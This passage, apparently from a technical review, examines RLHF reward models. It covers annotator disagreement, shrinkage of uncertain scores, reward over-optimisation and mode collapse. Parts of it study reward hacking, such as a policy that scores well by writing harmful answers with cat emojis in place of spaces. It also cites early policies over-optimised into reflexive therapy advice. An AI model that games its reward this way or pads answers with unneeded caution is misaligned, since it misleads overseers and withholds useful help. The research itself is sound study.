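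The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and developed ten categories of causes. These are the shares for the most common ones, and a pair can have more than one cause.

| Apparent cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
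| Level of technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| One refusal preferred to another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that annotators disagree mostly because they want different things, not because they make labelling mistakes. For example, one MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer lists considerations in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Two annotators can prefer different answers here without either being wrong.

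The researchers inferred the categories from reading the texts, and three of them agreed only moderately when they labelled the same pairs. Two answers can also differ in length when everyone agrees on the winner, so a difference in length doesn't prove that length caused the split. Some votes were surely careless, but examples like the necklaces make it hard to believe that carelessness explains most of the splits.

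### How large the gaps are on split pairs

Developers with several votes per pair usually train the reward model on the majority's choice. The score gap between responses A and B then estimates the chance that a majority of the panel prefers A, which depends on the panel's size. If each annotator independently prefers A with a probability of 60%, a majority prefers A 65% of the time with three annotators, 68% with five and about 98% with 101. The gap therefore grows with the panel even if annotators' preferences stay the same. Training on every vote keeps the target at 60%.

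Zhang and colleagues trained both Bradley-Terry and regression reward models, starting from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. For the Bradley-Terry models, the table below shows the average probability that the model gives to whichever answer it scores higher, so 50% would mean that it scores both equally. The regression models predict helpfulness ratings, and the table shows the average difference in points between the two answers. Agreed pairs are those where no annotator went against the majority's choice, and tied pairs are those that most annotators called ties.

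| Reward model and labels | Agreed pairs | Diverging pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Bradley-Terry, majority | 78.6% | 79.8% | 66.3% |
| MultiPref, Bradley-Terry, every vote | 66.9% | 66.3% | 58.0% |
| HelpSteer2, Bradley-Terry, majority | 75.1% | 72.2% | 67.3% |
| HelpSteer2, Bradley-Terry, every vote | 71.8% | 67.8% | 63.1% |
| HelpSteer2, regression, majority | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
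| HelpSteer2, regression, every vote | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.34 |

The researchers interpret their results to mean that reward models give decisive scores even where people are divided. The results for MultiPref with majority labels fully support this. The average probability is slightly higher for diverging pairs than for pairs on which annotators agreed, and it rises to 82% for pairs where annotators had significant preferences in both directions.

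HelpSteer2 supports it less well, because the reward models respond somewhat to disagreement on this data set. The gap is a little smaller on diverging pairs than on agreed pairs. In the regression model trained on majority labels, it shrinks about a quarter of the way to its size on ties, and in the Bradley-Terry model trained on every vote, it shrinks nearly half of the way.

A diverging pair shouldn't always have a score gap of zero. A pair with three votes against one counts as diverging, and the right probability for it is around 75%. The 66.3% that the every-vote model gives to MultiPref's diverging pairs might therefore be about right, but the 66.9% it gives to agreed pairs is much too low if annotators are close to unanimous about them. "Decisive" is a poor description of this model, since it gives both kinds of pair nearly the same moderate probability.

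### Telling split pairs from agreed ones

Averages can hide how well a score separates individual pairs, so Zhang and colleagues also measured this directly with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher reading to a randomly chosen strongly diverging pair than to a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. For an ordinary reward model, the researchers treated a small gap between the two responses' scores as a sign that annotators disagreed.

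Treating a small score gap as a sign that annotators disagreed worked slightly worse than guessing, which would get 0.5. The Bradley-Terry models got between 0.44 and 0.49 across the two data sets, whichever labels they were trained on. An off-the-shelf 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron family got 0.40 on MultiPref. Its gaps tended to be larger on the divided pairs, so treating a large gap as the warning sign would have given 0.60. This is possibly because people split strongly over very different answers, such as a refusal and a full reply, and ordinary training gives such pairs the largest updates.

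The researchers' own model, like the one by Siththaranjan and colleagues, gives each answer a mean and a standard deviation, but it makes fuller use of the votes. A difference in utility below 0.5 means a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 a slight preference, and a larger one a significant preference. Training brings the predicted probabilities of these outcomes close to the annotators' votes. It also accounts for people's tendency to give similar answers similar marks. The model treats a pair as likely to split annotators when the two standard deviations are large compared with the difference between the means.

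This model reached 0.615 on MultiPref, 0.16 above the Bradley-Terry model with majority labels, without losing accuracy at picking the preferred answer. On HelpSteer2 it reached 0.582. A classifier that predicted the probability of each of the five ratings, and flagged answers with a good chance of getting both a 1 and a 5, reached 0.648 there, about 0.16 above ordinary reward models.

The loss from distributional preference learning did worse under the same conditions. It detected splits a little better than chance, at 0.549 and 0.573, but picked the preferred answer only 53% and 57% of the time. It ignores ties and preference strength, and seems to need more information than a simple choice between two answers provides.

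A detector with an AUROC of 0.65 puts the wrong pair first about a third of the time. It might help developers choose which pairs to send to more annotators, but it can't replace asking the annotators.

### Language models as judges

Many reward models now learn from judgements by other language models, so it matters whether those judgements reflect disagreement among annotators. Zhang and colleagues gave the same kinds of pairs to a language model, using a common judging prompt that allows ties. On MultiPref, the model picked a winner for 73.1% of agreed pairs, 73.8% of diverging pairs and 42.6% of ties. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 64.6%, 57.3% and 51.9%, so there it picked a winner noticeably less often for diverging pairs than for agreed ones.

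The judge also showed consistent preferences on questions where people disagreed. When annotators disagreed about a refusal and a full reply, it chose the full reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. For ambiguous requests, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to clarifying questions, even though asking for clarification is often sensible.

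Zhang and colleagues then used their five-rating classifier to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that scores chatbots with a language-model judge. In 21 of these, some chatbots had complied and others had refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time. The researchers recommend dropping such prompts from general benchmarks. A developer who gets reward-model labels from a single judge risks collecting consistent votes on questions that would have divided a group of people.

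### Averaged or erased

Work from 2026 hasn't settled how best to represent these splits. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes predicting a probability for each rating on a fixed scale, and argues that this distribution can have two peaks when annotators fall into two camps. But the paper also treats a wide distribution as a sign that the model is unsure, which is different from annotators disagreeing. Training on pairwise choices doesn't determine the distribution's shape, because many distributions give the same probability that one answer beats another. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, still describe annotators' differing tastes as noise in the training signal, the assumption that Zhang and colleagues had challenged.

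Whether a single score averages disagreement or erases it seems to depend mainly on the labels used in training. Figures from Zhang and colleagues allow a rough check. On MultiPref, the reward model trained on majority labels gives its favoured answer an average probability of 76%, but it agrees with individual annotators only 66% of the time. For the model trained on every vote, both figures are 65%. On HelpSteer2, the average probability is 73% and the agreement 68% with majority labels, compared with 69% and 68% with every vote. How the researchers handled ties could shift these numbers, but the pattern is clear enough. Training on majority labels erases dissent and makes the score overconfident about what any one person wants, while training on every vote makes its confidence about right on average.

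That average still doesn't show which pairs annotators disagree on. An ideal learner would give large gaps to pairs they agree on and small gaps to pairs that split them, but only if it could identify the split pairs from their text. If it can't, its best prediction for both kinds is an intermediate probability, as the every-vote model gives on MultiPref. The low AUROC of models built to detect splits suggests that this is hard, at least with this much data.

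A data set with one vote per pair is a sample of individual opinions, so a network trained on it will tend toward the averaged score. A developer who pays for five votes per pair but keeps only the majority's choice spends more money to get a score that contains less information about disagreement.

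## What a policy does with the score: cautious answers and exploited errors

If the reward model discounts weak evidence about unfamiliar answers, the policy learns to write conventional ones. Without that discount, the policy learns to write strange answers that the reward model overrates.

### Two kinds of answer

Suppose the true quality of possible answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and conventional and unusual answers are equally good on average. The reward model's estimate of each answer's quality equals the true quality plus a random error. Conventional answers resemble thousands in the training data, so their error has a variance of 0.1. Unusual answers resemble few, so their error has a variance of 3.

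One conventional answer has a reading of 1.0 and one unusual answer has a reading of 2.4. High readings tend to contain some favourable error, so a reward model with the right variances would shrink each reading toward the average by dividing it by one plus the error variance. The result is the posterior mean, the average true quality of answers of that kind with that reading.

| | Conventional answer | Unusual answer |
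|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Posterior mean | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Chance that true quality exceeds 1.5 | 2.5% | 15% |
| Share after training with β = 0.1 | 96% | 4% |

The last row assumes that the score is the posterior mean and that the reference model gives both answers equally often. The gap of 0.31 then multiplies the odds of the conventional answer by exp(3.1), or about 22. With β = 1, the policy would give that answer only 58% of the time.

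Training nearly eliminates the unusual answer, even though it is six times as likely to be excellent and neither the reward model nor the objective penalises risk. It loses because the evidence for it is weak. With the smaller error, the same reading of 2.4 would give a posterior mean of 2.2, and the unusual answer would win easily.

### Why the cautious choice can be correct

If a user gets one answer, and its value to them equals its quality, the spread doesn't matter. Over many cases like this, the conventional answers would average 0.91 and the unusual ones 0.60. The unusual answer has a 15% chance of being excellent, but also a 24% chance of being worse than average, which almost never happens with the conventional one.

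*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short proof of the general case. Suppose each answer's score is its posterior mean quality given the comparison data. The policy picks an answer using only the prompt and the same data, so its choice adds no information about that answer's quality. The expected quality of its pick therefore equals the expected score. This is true of every policy, so the policy with the highest expected score also has the highest expected quality, under any limit on KL divergence from the reference policy.

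Over-optimisation can't happen on average with such a reward model. Even the highest-scoring of a million candidates is, on average, as good as its score indicates, because shrinkage already corrects for lucky errors.

The objective has to average over the possible qualities before applying the exponential. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the uncertainty is normal with standard deviation s, averaging exp(quality/β) instead in effect adds s²/(2β) to the score. At β = 0.1 this would add 3.75 to the unusual answer and 0.45 to the conventional one, which reverses the choice. That rule rewards uncertainty, which the standard objective does not depend on.

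### Where it costs something

Many users ask for several drafts and keep the best. The best of four independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so four unusual drafts like the one above would have an expected best of 1.49, compared with 1.22 for four conventional ones. Even with two drafts, the expected best is slightly higher for unusual ones. But a policy trained on the score of each answer separately will still write conventional drafts 96% of the time.

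This advantage depends on the drafts' qualities being independent. If four drafts share one unfamiliar style and the uncertainty is about the value of that style, they will all be good or all be bad, and the user gains little by choosing among them. The user also has to be able to tell which draft is best.

The defence of posterior means also requires the reward model's assumptions to be right. Suppose the error on unusual answers has a variance of 1, but the reward model shrinks the reading as if the variance were 3. An answer with a reading of 2.4 then has an expected quality of 1.2 but gets a score of 0.60, and the policy avoids the better answer. The score is also too low if unusual answers vary more in quality than the reward model assumes. This seems plausible, since unfamiliar writing includes both inspired ideas and nonsense. With a quality variance of 4 instead of 1, and an error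 variance of 3, the expected quality would be 1.37.

More labels could correct such a mistake, but the trained policy produces few of the answers that need them. Even with correct beliefs, there is a 37% chance that the unusual answer in the example is better than the conventional one. If a developer samples 1,000 answers from the original policy for labelling, about 500 are unusual. After training at β = 0.1, about 43 are. After a second round that starts from the trained policy and uses the same scores, about 2 are. With so few unusual answers to label, the evidence about them stays weak and their scores stay low.

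*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, raised a version of this concern. The researchers retrained their reward models on comparisons of the latest policies' answers, but noted that RLHF makes a policy's output less varied, which limits the diversity of the new data. To partly remedy this, they collected answers from several snapshots of the policy at once, taken at different stages of training.

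### Training on the chance of winning

Some methods reward an answer's chance of beating an opponent instead of its quality. IPO, for example, trains on the preference probability. With such methods, the spread of the quality estimate matters even for a single answer.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expresses an answer's win rate against the reference model as its rank among that model's answers. An answer better than 80% of them has a win rate of 80%. Ranks stop at 100%, so a brilliant answer scores barely higher than a very good one, while a disappointing answer can score much lower.

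In the example, the quality of the reference model's answers has a standard normal distribution, so an answer with posterior mean μ and standard deviation s beats one of them with probability Φ(μ/√(1 + s²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. An answer known to be worth 0.9 wins 82% of the time, but one with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.87 wins only 75%. For answers with a mean of −0.9, the same spread raises the win rate from 18% to 25%. Training on win rate therefore penalises spread when an answer's mean is above the reference average and rewards it when the mean is below.

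The choice of opponent can change which answer has the higher win rate. Against the reference model, the conventional answer wins 81% of the time and the unusual one 67%. Against a fixed answer of quality 1.5, the conventional answer wins 2.5% of the time and the unusual one 15%. The two win equally often against a fixed answer of quality about 1.07. A policy that has overtaken its reference model will usually give the better answer, so a win-rate reward adds to the pressure for reliable answers. A policy compared with a much stronger model would do better with riskier answers.

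### When the reward model doesn't shrink its readings

If the reward model uses each reading directly as the score, the unusual answer leads by 1.4. At β = 0.1, the trained policy then gives that answer almost every time, although the conventional answer is better on average.

The error grows when the reward model chooses among many answers. The highest of 50 draws lies about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, and the readings have a standard deviation of 2 for unusual answers and 1.05 for conventional ones. Among 50 answers of each kind, the highest reading is about 4.5 for the unusual answers and 2.4 for the conventional ones. A reward model that doesn't shrink these readings picks the unusual answer, which is worth about 1.1. One that shrinks them correctly cuts the 4.5 to 1.1 and the 2.4 to 2.1, so it picks the conventional answer, which is worth about 2.1.

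Picking the highest-scoring answer from a large pool selects for error. That answer's score usually includes a large error in its favour, and the reward model makes its largest errors on the answers least familiar to it.

In this case, selection still improves on a random answer, which is worth 0 on average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that this holds whenever quality and error are independent and normally distributed. On average, true quality is then a fixed fraction of the score, so it falls short of the score but never declines as the score rises. The paper concludes that a decline requires a different kind of error.

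Unequal errors are enough to produce this effect. Suppose only 1% of the answers are unusual, and best-of-n draws answers from this mixture and picks the one with the highest reading. The table gives averages calculated from the example's distributions.

| Answers drawn | Reading of the winner | Chance that it is unusual | True quality of the winner | True quality with correct shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
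| 10 | 1.6 | 2% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 10% | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 38% | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.1 | 87% | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 100,000 | 6.5 | over 99% | 1.6 | 4.2 |

Without shrinkage, true quality rises to 2.4 and then drops to 1.6 while the reading keeps climbing. Readings around 3 mostly belong to conventional answers and are nearly right. Conventional answers rarely get readings above 4.5, so readings that high mostly belong to the rare unusual answers and consist mainly of error. No answer has a built-in advantage, and the reward model overrates the answers that win only because it gives weak evidence as much weight as strong evidence.

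A systematic error can cause a steeper fall. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a generator writes three answers with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The score is 60% acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature that favours the third answer. If that feature is 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others, their scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective then gives these results:

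| β | Share of the third answer | Average score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild training helps because it mostly moves probability from the second answer to the first. Stronger training moves probability to the third. The score would have looked reliable on the generator's original output, because it ranks the two common answers correctly and the third is rare.

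*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score is harmless. Errors do harm when they differ between answers and favour the wrong ones.

### What low training error can't rule out

A reward model can be accurate on nearly all its training data and still have an exploitable error. In a summary of their 2025 ICML paper, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and their co-authors describe a chatbot whose reward model has learned to prefer refusals to harmful answers. Harmful answers can be written in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. Hardly any training examples look like that, so mistakenly giving this style a high score adds almost nothing to the average error. A policy that learns to use the style can then give harmful answers and still receive a high reward.

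A bad policy can provably be optimal for a reward model with average error below any chosen ε if the training data rarely cover what that policy does. A similar result holds for training with a penalty such as KL, though the coverage then has to be thinner. Without a penalty, some problems have no safe data set. For example, if ε is 1% and there are 100 bad policies whose answers don't overlap, at least one policy's answers must make up 1% of the data or less.

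This worst-case result shows that a reward model can look accurate and still have such a flaw, but the researchers say they don't know how often real training produces one.

### Early measurements

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in 2022, using a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human annotators. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, from three million to three billion parameters, learned from the labels. The researchers then optimised a policy against each small model and checked the results with the gold model. The gold model always picked the answer it scored higher, so the labels contained no annotator disagreement and all the error came from what the small models had failed to learn.

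The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point, the gain in gold score followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

Here a sets the initial improvement and b sets the later loss, and both depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. The researchers chose the curve's formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

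Larger reward models had a smaller b. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size made surprisingly little difference, since the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

A KL penalty did no more than stop the policy earlier. At a given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without it, though the researchers warn that this could depend on their training settings. In the two-kinds example, a penalty would likewise limit how far the policy moves toward the overrated answers, but it wouldn't correct their scores.

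Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike the training data. For instance, a reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. Their measurements are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it, and the table above shows that uneven noise could also contribute.

Bai and colleagues looked for the same problem in reward models trained on human comparisons. They split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, then optimised policies against one and scored them with the other. The two scores were close early in training, but later the reward model used for optimisation gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust. The check probably understates the problem, since both models can make the same mistake.

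They also found that reward models became less accurate when both answers in a pair had high scores. One model identified the preferred answer in 74% of pairs from the original policies, 70% from policies improved by selection, and 67% from policies trained with RLHF. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. The researchers also attribute it to a shortage of high-scoring examples.

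Reward models can make this kind of error confidently. In one test pair, a user asks how American presidential elections work. One answer admits to not knowing, and the other gives a polished explanation with false numbers. The reward models strongly preferred the false explanation. Anthropic researchers had written it by hand, so it was unusual compared with the training data, which contained only text from language models.

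### Later results

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, studied DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. The curve that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the divergence did about equally well, so the results support the rise and fall in win rates more than any exact formula.

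The abstract of *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, the paper also gives conditions for steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. "Inevitable" therefore seems too strong for imperfect reward models in general. The posterior mean is a clear exception because it is imperfect for any single answer but right on average.

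In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues calculated which errors matter most. They assumed that true quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and considered hypothetical reward models that reverse the order of some answers. Reversing the order of the best answers did little harm at a small KL divergence but ruined the win rate at a large one. A reward model that ranked only the top 10% correctly came close to the best possible result at a moderate divergence. By their formula, the trained policy at β = 0.1 takes 63% of its answers from the top tenth by score, so errors among lower-scoring answers have little effect.

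They then trained policies on rubrics, the lists of explicit criteria that some developers use instead of a learned score. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and refined some of them by comparing existing answers. Policies trained on the unrefined rubrics beat a stronger model on 31% of general prompts and 22% of medical ones. Policies trained on rubrics refined with several excellent and varied answers beat it on 40% and 34%. This fits the theory that distinctions among the best answers are valuable, but GPT-4.1 was also the judge, so the test measures how highly GPT-4.1 rated the policies' answers.

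Hong and colleagues trained policies using an eight-billion-parameter reward model with and without their penalty on the average score in each batch, which restrains extreme scores. The penalty made the policy's answers 40% shorter on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark and raised its win rate by 7%. The ordinary reward model had apparently given higher scores for extra length that the benchmark's judge didn't reward.

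In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues published the most direct measurements of how data affect the limit. In their theoretical model, where qualities are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the gain over the reference policy can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the chance that any given answer is relevant to the prompt. More optimisation stops helping once K passes the logarithm, because the data don't contain enough information to identify better answers. They recommend increasing K in proportion to log M.

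A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and the researchers trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They then used best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest gold score that each reward model reached. For the smallest model, √(log M), where M is the number of training pairs, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while log M explained 99.0% and √M explained 80%. Because the first two fits are so close, slow, logarithmic growth is much better established than the square root, though the two larger models favoured the square root more clearly. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 pairs to 300,000, raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

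The formula gives an upper limit. In the theory, a policy that optimises posterior means gets neither better nor worse beyond the recommended K. A large K is dangerous with real reward models because their scores aren't posterior means.

### Retraining and the missing labels

New labels on the policy's own answers should reduce exploited errors. Bai and colleagues tested this with two data sets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One came from their original policies, and the other was an even mixture from original, selected and RLHF-trained policies. Annotators clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

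If a and b stay the same from round to round, Gao and colleagues' curve implies that splitting a training run into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds b · d · log k to the final gold score. Going from two rounds to four would add only as much as going from one to two. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites experiments by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining also slowed over-optimisation but helped less with each round.

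Retraining probably corrects the scores of overrated answers more readily than those of underrated ones. The policy produces overrated answers often, so annotators soon see them and vote against them, but annotators rarely see underrated answers. Repeated rounds could therefore remove most exploited errors and leave excessive caution in place, unless developers also collect answers that the policy no longer favours.

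### Which push wins

In the two-kinds example, which kind of answer wins depends on the error variance implicit in the reward model's scores for unusual answers. The true variance is 3. With 50 answers of each kind, the typical winner is conventional if the implicit variance is above about 1.1 and unusual if it is below. A reward model can therefore underestimate its error considerably and still favour conventional answers. If the implicit variance is above 3, the scores are more cautious than the evidence warrants.

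Real reward models probably come closer to the right amount of shrinkage on familiar answers than on unfamiliar ones. Bai and colleagues found that their helpfulness models were very well calibrated on data like their training set, and that models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. Their later measurements, and those of Gao and colleagues, show scores that are much too high after heavy optimisation. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that optimisation changes which answers the policy gives, and therefore where the reward model has to extrapolate. So a single training run could favour conventional answers at first and exploit the reward model's errors later.

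Weaker optimisation, through a large β or a small n, reduces both problems. The policy seldom reaches the overrated answers, and it keeps some unusual answers that an overcautious score would otherwise have eliminated.

Both pushes are weak if the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance of these scores. A policy can therefore learn very slowly even from a reward model that ranks every pair correctly. If a policy writes only unusual answers, correct shrinkage lowers the variance of their scores from 4 to 0.25, which raises this minimum time by a factor of about 2.5. Shrinkage can thus slow learning on the prompts where the reward model has the least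 evidence.

Cautious answers can also come from exploiting a reward model's errors. At an early stage of the Anthropic project, many policies answered any remotely sensitive message with the same exaggerated advice, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed slight displeasure. Annotators for the harmlessness data had picked the more harmful of two answers, so the reward model learned what to avoid but saw few examples of a thoughtful reply to a difficult request. Optimising for a high score had pushed the policies into a region with little data, and their harmlessness scores ended up at the extreme top of the range in the training data. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised the policies for harmlessness.

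## Evidence that trained models play safe, and rival explanations

### Rhyming poems and stock jokes

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, it could write pages of flawless rhyming verse, which earlier GPT-3 models had barely managed, but readers soon noticed that it wrote hardly any other kind. Its poems had four-line stanzas, end rhymes and a cheerful ending, and they often kept rhyming after the user had asked for free verse. In *Generative AI mode collapse*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen lists this tendency among the side effects of RLHF, along with a recognisable prose style and an inability to produce random numbers.

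The proposed explanation is that annotators reliably pick poems that rhyme, because anyone who reads English can recognize rhyme but judging free verse takes practice. The reward model also has trouble judging rhyme because it reads text as tokens, which are chunks of letters turned into numbers. The tokens for "bough" and "cow" don't show that the words rhyme, so the reward model mostly knows the rhymes it has often seen in print. On this account, the policy learns to play safe by writing verse full of those rhymes and avoiding everything else, because the reward model can't assess the alternatives.

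Two studies from 2023 confirm the repetition. Jentzsch and Kersting, in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT, and over 90% of them were the same 25 jokes. Sawicki and colleagues, in *Bits of Grass*, gave GPT models 17 poems by Walt Whitman and asked for more in his style. Whitman is famous for not rhyming, but about three quarters of the results were in rhymed, regular verse. Telling the models in conversation to stop rhyming mostly failed.

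Neither study had access to a reward model, so the cause remains a conjecture, and some parts of it are more plausible than others. The part about annotators doesn't depend on any inability to hear rhyme. Suppose that 90% of annotators prefer a decent rhymed poem to a bland one, while only 60% prefer an equally good free-verse poem to the same bland one. The rhymed poem's score is then higher than the free-verse poem's by log(9) − log(1.5), or 1.8. This multiplies its odds relative to the free-verse poem by 6 at β = 1 and by 36 at β = 0.5, even if the reward model has unlimited data and predicts the annotators' vote shares exactly.

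The tokens might explain why the rhymes were so familiar. But the evidence that ChatGPT couldn't recognize rhymes was anecdotal and mixed. One user got six different explanations of a simple pun, all wrong, while another found that ChatGPT rhymed many unusual words correctly. A direct test would replace familiar rhymes in a set of poems with rare but true ones and check whether the reward model's scores fall. That requires the reward model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI hasn't published.

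### Convergence in current models

These examples come from models more than three years old. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence. The researchers selected 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times. They converted the answers into vectors with an embedding model and measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated ones. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request exceeded 0.8. Average similarities between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models gave the same nine words when asked for a motto for a social media page about success.

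A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to different requests have a similarity of about 0.1, which their revised paper calls a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding comparison, between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat themselves, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question in the same register.

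The critics also tested 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Among the 43 open-weight models whose answers Jiang and colleagues shared, the figure was 90.2%, though the prompt was worded slightly differently. The models converged strongly here, but answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

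It's also unclear how far the convergence departs from human writing. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that does the same might be reproducing human habits faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

The models can still produce the alternatives. When the prompt described the model as a poet known for startling imagery, or told it to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. This is roughly what we would expect if training had multiplied the probability of favoured answers, as the KL-penalised objective does, and left the others rare but possible.

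### Annotators' taste for familiar text

A policy could settle on conventional answers because people prefer them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have seen before and judge easily processed statements to be truer. If annotators do the same, the reward model learns

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x) + noise

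where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and log π_ref is its log-likelihood under the reference model, a measure of how typical the text is. The weight α is the strength of the bias.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. It was, and the estimate of α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B to measure typicality and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

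Putting the biased reward into the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

The exponent is greater than 1, so training exaggerates the reference model's existing tendencies. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. If the reference model produces one of two equally good jokes twice as often as the other, the trained model produces it about 100 times as often.

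The size of this effect is much less certain than its direction. *Verbalized Sampling* reports a fit to log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer. If two 100-token answers differ in log-likelihood by 0.1 per token and β = 0.1, the fitted per-token bias multiplies the odds of the more typical answer by exp(0.57), or about 1.8. Inserting the same α into the formula would multiply them by exp(57). The smaller figure, which is a moderate effect, follows from what the researchers measured.

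Matching answers on correctness does not control for clarity or completeness, and the clearer of two correct answers may well be more typical. Some of α could therefore reflect a sensible preference for better writing.

Typicality bias would produce the same conventional answers as an uncertain reward model, since unusual text is both less familiar to annotators and rarer in the training data. But the HelpSteer ratings come directly from people, so a reward model's uncertainty can't explain them. More comparisons reduce that uncertainty, but *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward still contains the annotators' taste.

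### Narrowing without a reward model

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, uses no reward model. If it narrows the model's outputs, a reward model's uncertainty can't have caused that part of the narrowing.

An informal test in 2023 compared three OpenAI models: a base model that only continued text, a model with supervised fine-tuning on highly rated answers, and a model trained with RLHF. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, the supervised model heavily favoured 97, but the RLHF model did not. Across four such prompts, no model consistently gave the least varied answers.

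That result counts against a special role for RLHF, though the test measured only the choice of the next token. Collapse can also happen over a whole text, when stories vary in every sentence but all end the same way. Researchers at OpenAI once over-optimised a GPT model for positive sentiment, and its stories ended in wedding parties whatever the prompt.

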